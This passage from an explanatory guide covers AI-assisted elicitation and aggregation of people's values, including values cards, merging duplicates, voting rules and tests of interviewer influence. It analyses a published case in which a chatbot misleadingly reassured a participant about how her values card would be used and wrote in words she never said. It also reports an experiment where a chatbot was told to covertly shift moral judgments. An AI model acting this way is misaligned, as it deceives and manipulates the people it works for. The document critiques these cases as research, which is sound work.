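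De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) argue in *Beyond Value Elicitation* that people often can't put their values into words until they face a conflict. In their role-playing games, participants play themselves in a realistic setting. A game master describes the scene, plays the other characters and works out the consequences of each choice, while the players explain their decisions to one another. The researchers gather more information in follow-up sessions. They record each decision in a table, along with what influenced it inside and outside the game, and a language model uses the tables to write a moral profile of each player.

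A town could set its game on the first morning of the street closure: "Your neighbour can't walk far and needs to get to the pharmacy. She asks you to move the barrier so she can drive through. What do you do?" In the follow-up session, the interviewer might ask, "What were you thinking about when you moved it? Would you have done the same if nobody else had been playing?"

De Ninno and colleagues tested the profiles by using them to predict how participants would respond to new dilemmas. Predictions improved when the language model analyzed how a player's actions related to their motives and their knowledge of the subject. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept. Games take far longer to prepare and run than interviews, and players may act partly to impress the group. Games make most sense when there are few participants and the decision is one that people find hard to imagine.

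### One interview, turn by turn

Klingefjord and colleagues published a complete interview that shows both how well this kind of questioning can work and how it can go wrong. The GPT-4 chatbot asked how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl considering an abortion. The participant said the girl shouldn't have one because life is sacred to God, the baby has a soul, and it would be murder. The researchers had a language model rate how ideological people's first answers to this question were, and hers scored highest.

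The chatbot restated this as a belief in the sacredness of life and in following religious teaching, and asked her for a personal story about a decision based on those values. She instead repeated her first position with a new argument, citing the commandment against killing and adding that God had never exempted babies from it.

The chatbot then asked a more specific question, about a difficult decision that her faith had guided and what she had paid attention to. This time she answered from her own life. She had once thought she was pregnant, and although she was already a Christian, she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. Her faith hadn't guided her in that case, which was probably more revealing than the kind of example the chatbot had asked for.

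The chatbot replied that she must have been torn between her situation and her faith, though she hadn't said so. When it asked what stood out looking back, she said she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. She gave her fullest answer when it asked what in particular she paid attention to in such moments. She said she thinks about how others would feel and not just about herself. She remembered how scared and worried she had been, and that she hadn't fully considered the outcome of her actions.

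A values card needs details like these, and they also bear directly on how to answer a frightened girl. At this point the chatbot could have asked what she wished somebody had said to her.

The chatbot instead asked whether these things opened up new possibilities and helped her towards the right path. She said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible, which has guidance for almost any circumstance. It then asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said it did.

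The card that followed was called "Religious Adherence". According to its summary, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It listed feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not adhering to them, and situations where they guide decisions. The participant had never mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card left out her fear and her concern for how others would feel. It matched her answers to the last two questions, in which the chatbot had practically invited her to agree.

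She accepted the card "as long as the person is a Christian". She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her not to worry, because the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. When it asked whether she was satisfied with the card, she said no. The chatbot then said the purpose was to understand how ChatGPT should interact with her specifically, and asked again. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

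### What happened to her condition

The chatbot's reassurance was misleading. Its opening question had been about how ChatGPT should answer other people, and Klingefjord and colleagues were collecting cards to build a single set of values for training a model that many people would use. If other participants had judged her card the wisest for some context, it could have shaped answers to users of any religion. She understood the card's purpose more accurately than the chatbot described it, and she agreed only after two misleading explanations.

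The published card omits her condition. It refers to the user's religious beliefs, whatever they are, and the transcript contains no revised version. The omission makes no difference in the case she was asked about, because the girl is a Christian, but it matters once the card is applied to other cases, and the researchers wanted cards that would generalise. They stored a context, such as advising someone in distress, with each comparison between values. But a language model wrote those contexts from the original questions, so a participant had no obvious way to limit her own value.

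Klingefjord and colleagues treat the interview as a success because it turned a slogan into something much less ideological. Other people can accept the card more easily than her first answer, but partly because the chatbot left out the part they would object to most. Organisers may well decide that a public chatbot should treat all religions alike, but they should do so openly when they combine the records, so that she can see she lost the argument. If the interviewer makes that decision for them, the records will show more agreement than there is.

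A better reply would have been honest about the stakes: "Your card could affect how ChatGPT answers people of other religions. Shall I write that it applies only when the person is a Christian?" The interviewer could then have asked what ChatGPT should do if a Muslim girl sent the same question. A card closer to what she said might apply to Christians facing a frightening decision. It would list how scared the person is, how others would feel, what the full outcome would be and what the Bible says about it.

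### When the questions aren't working

**The person repeats a slogan.** When asked for a story, the participant answered with a commandment. Rewording the question to ask about one difficult decision was enough to get a fuller answer. If that fails, the interviewer can ask what good the slogan protects, or whom the person admires for living by it. Presenting a case where following the slogan leads to an uncomfortable conclusion may also work, but it can feel like an attack, so the interviewer should say that there is no right answer. Some people will still have nothing to add, and the interviewer should then record the slogan as a position and leave the value blank.

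**The interviewer supplies the value.** Two warning signs are a run of questions the person can answer with yes and a record containing words the person never used. The interviewer can fix this by going back to the last thing the person said at length and asking an open question about it, such as "You said you were scared. What would have helped?" Before anyone sees a record, the interviewer or a second language model should match each phrase to something in the transcript and delete any that don't match. That check would have removed "loyalty" and "blessing" from the card. It wouldn't have caught what the card left out, so someone should also look through the person's longest answers for anything missing.

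**The answers become too general.** Most people who are asked "why" often enough will arrive at happiness, family or security. These answers may be true, but they no longer help to explain why two people disagree. The answers were similarly general in 20 conversations that van der Veek studied, in which a language model encouraged people to reflect on their values about public safety. Two human coders found only eight values across all 20, including safety, privacy, fairness and trust. A supporter and an opponent of street cameras could both name all four. The value cards he proposes therefore include a summary of what the word meant in that conversation.

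When an answer is very general, the interviewer should ask for something more concrete. If a library user says she wants longer opening hours because they would make her happy, the interviewer can ask, "What would be happening in the library on an evening when you felt happy?" She might say that her son would be reading aloud to her and nobody would be hurrying them out. It also helps to ask what she would give up, for example, "Would you still want the longer hours if the children's room had to close at five?" The interviewer should record the most general answer that still distinguishes her from someone who wants something else.

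## Choosing the form of the value record and merging duplicates

After an interview, someone has to record what the person cares about in a form that others can compare and combine. Every form leaves out some of what the person said, and the choice of form limits which aggregation rules the organisers can use.

### One resident in several forms

Ruth, an invented resident, opposes a company's plan to put eight wind turbines on the ridge above her village. She tells the interviewer that the company had already drawn its map when it first met the residents, and that she would like her granddaughter to know the ridge as she did. She has nothing against wind power, and would probably accept three turbines at the old quarry if the village helped to plan them. The table shows how five kinds of record might store this.

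| Form | Ruth's record |
|---|---|
| Weighted list of objectives | Unspoilt ridge 40, residents' say 30, clean power 20, quiet 10 |
| Profile on fixed categories | Schwartz values, from 1 to 6: universalism 5.2, security 4.9, tradition 4.6, self-direction 4.5, achievement 2.4, and five more. Or moral foundations: loyalty 1.1, purity 0.9, care 0.8, and 0 for equality, proportionality and authority |
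| Means-end chain | Turbines on the ridge → the company chose the site alone → residents couldn't change the plan → people who live with a change should help to shape it |
| Free-text statement | "I don't want turbines on the ridge. Nobody asked us until it was settled, and once they're up my granddaughter will never see it as it was. I'd think again about the quarry if we planned it together." |
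| Choice model | A formula that predicts she would rank the quarry first, no wind farm second and the ridge last |

To use the weighted list, an analyst scores each option from 0 to 10 on every objective and takes the weighted average. Suppose the ridge plan scores 0 for the landscape, 0 for residents' say, 10 for clean power and 3 for quiet. Its average is 2.3. The quarry plan, with 8, 8, 4 and 7, gets 7.1, and building nothing, with 10, 5, 0 and 10, gets 6.5. Ruth would therefore rather have a small wind farm than none, which a yes-or-no vote would not have revealed. The list keeps her trade-offs, and most aggregation rules can use it, because organisers can average the weights across residents or turn each person's scores into a ranking. But it leaves out her reasons, and the weights depend on the options being compared. If the company wanted only one small turbine on the ridge, Ruth should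 give the landscape a weight below 40.

A category profile is a set of scores. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), for example, participants completed a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, and the researchers calculated a mean score for each of ten values. Organisers can average such profiles or group people with similar ones. But Ruth's profile contains nothing about the ridge or the meeting. A neighbour who wants the turbines because of climate change could have the same scores, since universalism covers both protecting nature and caring about everyone's welfare. Ruth's wish for the village to have a say also doesn't fit neatly into these categories. The category descriptions in *MoVa* (2025) place independence, privacy and choosing one's own goals under self-direction, whereas Ruth wants to plan something with other people.

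Profiles also can't be used to pick a winner until somebody has scored each option on each category. A choice model adds that step. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes each person by weights on six moral foundations, which are broad types of moral concern, and each option by how strongly it fits each foundation, from −2 to 2. The predicted score is the sum of weight times fit. If the ridge plan's fit is −2 for loyalty, −2 for purity and 1 for care, Ruth's score for it is 1.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = −3.2. On the same three foundations, the quarry's fits of 1, −1 and 1 give it a score of 1.0, and no wind farm's fits of 0, 1 and −1 give it 0.1.

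Such a model can rank options that nobody had proposed when Ruth gave her interview, so any voting rule that takes rankings can use its output. The rankings don't show how strongly she feels, because doubling all her weights would leave her ranking unchanged. Freedman's fitted models put 86–91% of pairs of answers in the right order, but the people were simulated and Freedman had specified their true weights. If the software had learned its own dimensions from data instead of using named foundations, Ruth might see that the model had her ranking wrong but not why.

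Laddering produces a means-end chain, which is much easier for her to check. The chain also points to a remedy, since the company could consult residents before choosing a site. It omits how much each step matters and anything outside the chain, such as her granddaughter. Analysts can map common reasons by counting how many residents make the same link, but this doesn't identify a winning option.

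The free-text statement keeps the most detail, including her condition about the quarry. The moral profiles that De Ninno and colleagues write after their role-playing games are longer versions of this form. No rule can do arithmetic on statements, so other residents have to read and vote on them, or somebody has to draft a common text. Organisers should still keep the statement alongside any other form they use, for as long as the consent terms allow, because they can produce a profile or a chain from it later but can't reconstruct it from a profile.

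### What a values card contains

The values card is meant to keep the detail of a statement in a standard format. Klingefjord and colleagues start from *attentional policies*, which they define as "criteria that a person pays attention to when making a choice". They draw on research that models a choice as a series of smaller decisions, each using some criterion to keep or reject an option. The things a person notices while choosing therefore show which criteria they are using.

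The chatbot produces a card in three steps:

1. It collects the person's attentional policies. Ruth's might be whether the company has planning permission, how far the turbines are from her house, whether residents can still change the plan, whether the planners listen to people who know the ridge, and whether a later generation could undo the work.
2. It removes policies that are merely instrumental to the choice. The ones left are *constitutive*, meaning that the person sees paying attention to them as part of living well. For Ruth, planning permission and distance would go.
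3. It adds a title and a short summary.

Strictly, the value is the list: a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. The title and summary only make it easier to recognise. Ruth's card might read:

> **A say while it still counts**
>
> Plan changes to a place with the people who will live with them.
>
> - CHANCES for residents to alter the plan before anyone signs it
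> - MOMENTS when planners listen to someone who knows the ground
> - WAYS for the next generation to undo what we build

The card is specific enough to use in judging a plan Ruth has never seen. It doesn't record how much she would give up for a say, and her attachment to the ridge itself would need a second card. Organisers can count how many people hold each card or ask participants which of two cards is wiser, but they still have to work out which option fits the winning card best.

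To test whether cards carry over between scenarios, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from their own scenario and from two others. Participants judged cards wise for their own scenario about equally often whether the cards came from other scenarios (38.3%) or from their own (38.2%). This is encouraging, but the software had picked the cards for their similarity to each participant's own value, so the ones from other scenarios were already likely to appeal.

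### Three cards for honesty

Klingefjord and colleagues give a card for each of the three kinds of honesty described earlier, and the differences between them affect what people do. Suppose a council officer has to tell Ruth's village how loud the turbines will be, but has only a computer forecast.

| Card | What its holder pays attention to | What the officer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Limits of the methods, and the line between fact and speculation | Give the margin of error, and correct the forecast once there are measurements |
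| Honest Exchange | How listeners could misread the words, and what they could add | Ask what residents take the number to mean, and what they have heard at other wind farms |
| Embodied Authenticity | Whether the words feel true in the body, even when they are risky to say | Admit to private doubts about the scheme |

An officer who feels completely settled about a wrong forecast satisfies Embodied Authenticity and fails Epistemic Humility. If the village voted for "honesty", the officer wouldn't know which of these values residents wanted, and many residents might be disappointed.

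### The case for structured records

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems and institutions need records with this kind of structure, which they call thick models of value. They criticise two simpler alternatives.

The first is a preference ordering, which shows that a person ranks A above B but not why. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the ordering is the same either way. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the orderings make this look like a difference in taste. They leave out the groups' actual reasons, such as finding the truth or protecting people's dignity, which the groups could discuss and perhaps reconcile. Edelman and colleagues add that collecting preferences already requires some theory of value. An interviewer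 could ask about endless comparisons, and only someone who knows what integrity involves would think to ask about keeping a promise under pressure.

Plain text can record the reasons behind a value, but it places no limits on what people write, so it also lets in slogans. "Family values" may stand for a worked-out position or just signal which side somebody is on. Text can also be too vague to apply. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student asking an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful could mean supplying the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining only the concepts. They want a format closer to a grammar, which restricts the form of a value without dictating its content. The values card does this by excluding instrumental criteria. Other approaches they describe require a value to have a basis in people's practices, to hold up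 from several points of view, or to improve on an earlier value.

The criticisms are stronger than the evidence for the alternative. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their main worked example is the values-card study, which three of their core contributors wrote, so it isn't independent support. A card is also still text, so two officials could disagree about what counts as a chance to alter the plan, just as they could about what counts as helpful.

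Cards have practical drawbacks too. Ruth's card can't be subtracted from her neighbour's or averaged with it, so comparing them takes judgment. Another drawback is that a language model writes the wording. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what a model suggested and they accepted. Their warning is about plain text, but it applies equally to cards, as the "Religious Adherence" card showed.

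### When expert coders disagree

Readers can also make interviews comparable by sorting each transcript into fixed categories, which researchers call coding. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and language models do this, using 12 two-hour interviews with residents of China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, read English translations and marked the most prominent of Schwartz's 58 specific values, which the researchers then grouped into his ten broad ones. A majority vote among the experts decided the top three values for each interview.

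The experts often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then scored each expert against the other experts' combined answer, and scored four language models against the majority answer.

| Coder | Choosing the same three values (F1) | Putting them in the same order (RBO) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.2 | 52.0 |
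| Qwen3 | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 24.9 | 17.9 |

Both scores have a maximum of 100. On the F1 score, two lists of three values with two in common get 67, and picking three of the ten at random gets 30 on average. The best model therefore matched about 1.7 of the three values, and with only 12 interviews, its small gap from the experts is weak evidence of a real difference. It was clearly worse than the experts at ordering the values. All four models assigned security much more often than the experts did. If a council coded its interviews this way, residents might appear more worried about safety than they are.

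Combining the answers of three models by majority vote raised the F1 score by about 9.5 points over the average single model, but it may not remove the bias towards security, which the models share. Qwen3's answers were more consistent across differently worded prompts than the experts' answers were with one another (an alpha of 0.548), but consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. The models were open and fairly small, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Stronger models may do better, but deciding what counts as a correct answer would be just as hard.

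*Whose Values?* (2025) shows how readers can reasonably find different values in the same text. Two participants read a social media post about an American football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One found caring and dependability in it, reasoning that people should thank those who inspire them. The other found achievement, because the story was about the player's success.

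Agreement among coders after discussion doesn't prove there was one right answer. In *Charting the Moral Universe* (2026), three researchers derived 68 values in nine clusters from 1,185 passages in 20 interviews about data visualisation. They kept moving values between clusters until all three were satisfied. They expected other analysts to find many of the same values, but said that their own backgrounds had influenced how they read the interviews.

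Some codings are still wrong. No careful reader of Ruth's interview would say that she mainly wants excitement. But several codings of the same interview can be defensible, and a majority vote among coders hides this. If four of six coders find tradition in her interview and three find universalism, the record should include both counts. Unlike the football player in the post, Ruth can also say which description fits her better. Organisers can repeat the aggregation with each coder's labels in turn. If the result changes, it depends on who read the transcripts as well as on what residents said.

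### How the 2024 trial merged its cards

Cards avoid fixed categories, but hundreds of interviews produce many cards that say nearly the same thing. Klingefjord and colleagues merged them during the trial:

1. They began with an empty pool of standard cards.
2. After each interview, a model wrote a card for the participant but didn't show it to them yet. The software converted the card's attentional policies into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looked for nearby cards in the pool. It ignored titles and summaries.
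3. A language model judged whether any nearby card expressed the same value.
4. If one did, the participant saw the standard card and said how well it represented what they cared about.
5. If none did, the new card joined the pool.

The model was supposed to merge two cards only if all four of these conditions held:

- Someone told to follow one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other.
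- A person who had expressed one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about.
- The cards were about equally detailed.
- The people behind the cards would regard any remaining difference as an oversight, and would agree to correct both.

The 500 participants ended up with 85 distinct values, or about six people per value. When the researchers asked afterwards, 95% felt that their merged card represented them well. This check is useful but weaker than it seems, because participants confirmed the standard card without seeing their own draft beside it, so they couldn't easily notice what merging had dropped. Showing both cards and asking what is missing would be a stricter test.

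The order in which people arrive can also affect which cards merge. If card B is similar enough to merge with either A or C, but A and C are too different to merge with each other, the result depends on which card enters the pool first. If B does, all three people end up with B. If A or C does, B merges into it and the remaining card stays separate. Organisers can check for this by rerunning the merging in a different order.

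### How duplicates split the vote

Failing to merge duplicates can change which value wins. Suppose 17 residents each support one card. Ten hold the same value as Ruth, but the software has left it on two cards, "A say while it still counts" and "Planning together", with five supporters each. The other seven support "Clean power for everyone", which wins, although merging the duplicates would have produced a card with ten supporters.

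Voting theorists call such duplicates *clones*. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, calls two options perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them leaves the result essentially unchanged. Counting only first choices, as above, fails this test. Instant runoff passes it by repeatedly eliminating the option with the fewest first-choice votes and transferring those ballots to each voter's next choice. If Ruth's ten allies rank their two cards first and second, one card is eliminated with five votes, the other rises to ten, and clean power loses.

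Freedman uses instant runoff for this reason, because language models tend to write clusters of similar answers that would otherwise split their supporters. Cards written by one model probably cluster in the same way. But real duplicates are rarely perfect. Delemazure proves that with four or more options, instant runoff and two other well-known clone-proof rules can't guarantee protection if even a small share of voters rank another option between the near-duplicates. In data from Scottish local elections, small jury deliberations and figure-skating judges, however, removing one of two options was less likely to change the winner the closer the two were to being clones. A ranking rule is therefore a sensible safeguard, but organisers still need to merge obvious duplicates.

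### Mergers that hide a difference

Merging too readily causes the opposite problem. Suppose the software combines ten residents' cards into one called "Local say", which beats clean power by ten votes to seven. The council concludes that residents want to decide for themselves and holds a ballot on the company's ridge plan, and the plan passes. Six of the ten are satisfied, because to them a say means a fair vote. Ruth and the other three are dissatisfied because they cared about being able to change the plan before it was settled and undo it later, and the ballot offered neither.

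The first merging condition should have kept these cards apart, since someone who looks for a fair ballot isn't necessarily looking for chances to redraw the map. The cards could easily have had identical titles, which is a good reason to compare only their attentional policies. Organisers can also put a case to both groups: "Suppose 60% of the village votes for the ridge plan exactly as the company drew it. Has the village had its say?" If the groups answer differently, they need separate cards.

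With the cards separated, clean power now leads with seven votes, ahead of a fair vote with six and shared planning with four. Whoever merges the cards can therefore influence the result, perhaps without meaning to. Organisers can reduce this risk by merging before anyone sees the vote totals. If they also keep every original card attached to its merged version, they can count the votes under both a strict and a loose merger. When the winners differ, as they do here, the organisers should show Ruth and the other nine both cards and ask each person which one they meant.

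## Checking whether the interview changed or invented the value

According to Ruth's card, people who live with a change should help to plan it. She may have believed that for years, or she may have opposed the turbines because she loves the ridge and thought of the principle only when an interviewer kept asking her why. The card would look the same in both cases, and she would probably approve it. But if the interview produced the principle, a different interviewer might have led her to another one, and the council would be giving weight to something that depended on who happened to interview her.

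### People often have no value ready

In 1980 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein described many values as *labile*, meaning easily changed. They argued that people know what they want in familiar matters but may have no settled view on new or complicated ones. If asked about these, people work out an answer on the spot, and details of the question affect it.

Suppose a town of 100,000 people asks residents whether to pay for safer junctions. It could tell them that the work would save three lives a year, or that it would cut each resident's yearly risk of dying on the roads from 0.010% to 0.007%. The two descriptions are equivalent, but saving three lives will probably sound more worthwhile. A resident who has never weighed road deaths against taxes has little besides the description on which to base an answer.

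Gregory Maio and James Olson argued in 1998 that people rarely hear anyone challenge values that almost everyone shares, such as equality, and so never work out reasons for them. In their experiments, people who analysed their reasons for such values then changed their ratings of how important the values were. Laddering consists largely of asking people for reasons, so it could change their ratings too.

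However, people's values aren't endlessly flexible. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's overall ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values that are active during a particular judgment, which depend on the context. An interview can therefore distort the record of a person's values without inventing any. Ruth may care about both the ridge and having a say, and the interviewer's questions may have led her to think mainly about one of them.

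### Forming a value is not always a fault

Someone who has never considered how a village should decide on a wind farm has no view to report. If she forms one by thinking carefully, that view may be a better guide than her first reaction. Charles Taylor argued that putting what matters to us into words partly shapes it. If he is right, there may be no finished value for the interviewer to find. Organisers of deliberative polls also expect people to change their minds.

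In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) consider whether an AI interview prompts this kind of inner deliberation. They conclude that researchers have no clear way to tell whether a person's true attitude is the quick answer or the one given after an interview.

I think it is more useful to ask how the person arrived at the value. If the interviewer asks Ruth about a time when others made a decision without consulting her, and she remembers the closure of the village school, she is reasoning from her own experience. If the interviewer says "It sounds as though local democracy matters to you" and she agrees, the idea came from the interviewer. In good reflection, people draw on their own lives or on information they can check, and they are free to reach a different conclusion. They should still accept the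 result after learning how the interviewer worked. With steering, the result depends on what the interviewer wanted or happened to suggest.

A transcript doesn't always show whether the interview changed or invented a value, because even an open question directs attention. Asking Ruth about past decisions makes her more likely to talk about having a say than about birds or noise. Organisers therefore need to compare the results different interviewers get.

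### Three experiments with different instructions

Three recent experiments measured people's opinions or values before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Austin and colleagues told their chatbot to ask questions without leading people, and Rahman and colleagues told theirs to help people think without recommending anything. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told theirs to persuade people.

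| | Austin and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,243 US adults | 200 US adults | 53 young adults in Hong Kong |
| Conversation | Up to three follow-up questions on each of two issues | Up to 10 minutes on someone else's dilemma | 5 minutes on each of four immoral acts |
| Comparison | No interview, or a fixed "why" question | Reading a fixed AI-written text | Small talk with a chatbot |
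| Last measurement | End of the same survey | After the next task in the same session | 14–16 days later (47 people) |

**Asking for reasons.** In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, participants rated whether undocumented immigrants should have a legal way to stay in the United States and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. One group then explained each answer to an AI interviewer, a second answered the question "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", and a third gave no explanation. All three groups answered the same rating questions again at the end of the survey.

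People who talked to the AI moved slightly further from the middle of the scale than people who explained nothing, by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. The most anyone could move on this measure was 3 points. The immigration figure is equivalent to about six people in every 100 moving one step outwards and the rest not moving. The fixed question produced shifts of 0.057 on immigration and 0.024 on tariffs, although these estimates are also compatible with no effect. Explaining an opinion may therefore polarise people a little, whether the prompt is an AI interview or a fixed question.

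The AI interview raised the share of people who changed their immigration rating at all by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for the fixed question. Deliberate persuasion is an unlikely cause. The researchers had a language model check the transcripts, and it flagged the interviewer for pushing back in about 5% of interviews. A closer look suggested that this was an overestimate.

Another group talked to the AI before rating anything. Their immigration ratings were 0.35 points more favourable to legal status than those of the other groups, but their tariff ratings showed no such difference. In the survey, this group was also told that they had now "thought it through", which may itself have affected their ratings.

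The order also changed the reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they gave a rating first, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. An analyst could easily record these reasons as different values. The 15-minute interview described earlier asks for a position first, and this experiment gives no reason to think that either order is neutral.

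*AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a summary from IDEA at The Ohio State University of the study Ryan Kennedy led, recommends treating AI interviewers as a possible source of attitude change as well as a measurement tool. That seems right, but the attitude changes were small, and the experiment doesn't show whether they lasted beyond the survey.

**Offering considerations.** Rahman and colleagues asked people to write advice on three real dilemmas and complete part of Schwartz's values questionnaire after each one. During the second dilemma, three groups talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a fourth read a fixed text. The researchers told the models not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma.

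People who talked to a model shifted towards personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as caring for others. On a scale from 1 to 6, they shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than the reading group. This was mainly because they rated self-enhancement higher, and they reported little or no drop in concern for others. The differences between the groups had disappeared by the end of the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

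Besides asking questions, these models chose which considerations to raise, because every conversation began with the participant asking for the main things worth weighing. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the comparison group's reading, and the extra time to think may explain part of the shift. The comparison group read AI-written text, so the experiment can't show how people would have changed without any AI.

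The result is still a warning for anyone who writes a value record straight after an interview, because the shift was largest then. Asking people whether they liked the interviewer wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they rated all the models favourably and the researchers found no reliable link between their ratings and how far their values shifted.

**Instructed persuasion.** Teng and colleagues asked people to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. For half of the acts, a chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. It used questions and comparisons, and was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing.

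Ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and were 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that started low rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, though only 26 people contributed to these averages. Participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as one that chatted about topics such as cats and dogs. The researchers infer that people were unaware of the influence, but someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it is influencing them.

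The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title, because changing a judgment of a particular act is not the same as changing a value. The chatbot also always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Thinking about an act for five minutes might moderate someone's view without any persuasion, and the small talk can't rule this out because it was about something else. In the small-talk condition, ratings that began above 5 held steady at first but had also fallen two weeks later, so the evidence for an immediate effect is stronger than the evidence that it lasted.

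We can't tell from this experiment how much a neutral interviewer changes people. But the results suggest that polite questions can be persuasive, so organisers should read and publish an interviewer's full instructions rather than judge it by its tone.

### Why "yes, that is my value" is weak evidence

In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a paper survey about moral questions. After participants had marked how far they agreed with each statement, a conjuring trick replaced some of the statements with their opposites, so someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have rejected it. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers.

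Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. Some participants may have had weak opinions or not reread the statement carefully, but the same may be true of people checking a value record. Even if Ruth can fluently explain why a card suits her, the card may not have come from what she said.

A simpler problem is that people tend to say yes, as they did in the chatbot trial by Barari, Sepulvado and colleagues. Depending on the question, respondents confirmed 92–96% of the categories the chatbots proposed, while human coders agreed with 61–91%. The gap was especially large for the question most like a values interview, in which people gave reasons for their view of the economy. Respondents confirmed 96% of those categories, and coders agreed with 67%. Across the questions, respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders chose it for 10–40% of answers.

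Respondents know what they meant better than coders do, so the coders may have been wrong in some of these cases. But suppose the coders were right about the economy question, and respondents confirmed every correct category. Out of 100 proposed categories, 67 would be correct and 33 wrong. Since respondents confirmed 96, they would have accepted 29 of the 33 wrong ones. A "yes" would raise the chance that a category was correct only from 67% to 70% (67 out of 96).

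If people accepted only a fifth of the wrong categories, a "yes" would raise the chance that a category was right to 91%. A confirmation is therefore stronger evidence when people rarely accept wrong records. This makes the 95% approval of merged cards in the 2024 values-card trial hard to interpret, since agreeable participants could have approved worse cards at a similar rate.

### Running the checks

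Participants rate the options and a few considerations, such as how much the ridge and clean power matter to them, both before and after the interview. Using different but equivalent questions the second time keeps people from simply repeating their earlier answers. Rahman and colleagues split Schwartz's 57 items into three sets of 19, and tested them on 100 other people to check that the sets gave similar scores. Because giving a rating first can affect the interview, organisers can ask a random half of participants the advance questions and compare the two halves' value records.

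People's answers change for reasons unrelated to the interview, such as a news story or a second look at the question. To account for this, organisers can randomly assign some participants to give both sets of ratings first and be interviewed afterwards, so nobody has to lose their say. If there are enough participants, another group can answer a single fixed "why" question instead, which helps separate the effect of explaining oneself from the effect of the interviewer.

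A common rule of thumb is that, with one measurement per person, each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, close to what Rahman and colleagues found, requires about 100 people per group, and detecting a shift of 0.1 requires 1,600. A study in one village can detect large effects of the interview but not very small ones.

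**Randomising the interviewer and the wording.** Organisers can randomly assign each participant to one of two language models and one of two versions of the guide. One guide might ask "Why does that matter?" and the other "What did you pay attention to?" Suppose Ruth's card fits 40 of the 100 people who got one guide and 22 of the 100 who got the other. The gap of 18 percentage points is nearly three times its standard error of 6.4, so it is unlikely to be chance. But with 20 cards, about one would show a gap of at least two standard errors by chance, so organisers should repeat the comparison on new participants before acting on a single difference.

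Models can agree with each other and still be biased. All three models in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues shifted people in the same direction, so comparing the models with each other would have revealed little of the problem. Including some human interviewers and a group that isn't interviewed makes a shared bias easier to detect.

The interviewer can show the participant **decoy cards**, which did not come from the participant's interview. Ruth might see her own card, another resident's "Clean power for everyone", and an invented card called "Leave it to the experts", which favours letting planners settle the details without consulting residents. All three should be equally long and well written. The interviewer tells Ruth that some of the cards aren't hers, so that she isn't deceived, and asks her which card came from her interview and which cards describe things she cares about.

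A person may accept a decoy because they actually hold that value. Ruth, for example, has nothing against wind power and may sincerely care about clean power too. The useful decoys are therefore ones that conflict with what the person said, such as "Leave it to the experts". If 12 of 60 residents accept a conflicting card, the estimated rate of false acceptance is 20%, give or take about 10 percentage points.

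Two weeks later, a different interviewer, who hasn't seen the original record, asks the participant about the same case. The participant sees the old card, again mixed with decoys, only after answering, because starting with "Do you still agree with this?" would invite another automatic yes. The uninterviewed group should answer again at the same time, because people's judgments can drift without any persuasion, as the ratings in the small-talk condition of Teng and colleagues' experiment show.

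A value that lasts may still have come from the interviewer, since the effects of persuasion can last. Organisers can look for temporary shifts by asking people again after a delay, and for steering by the interviewer by varying who or what conducts the interview.

### What counts as failure

Organisers should decide what counts as failure before they see any results, or they will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The limits below are reasonable starting points for about 100 people per condition, but no experiment has established them.

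| Check | Failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
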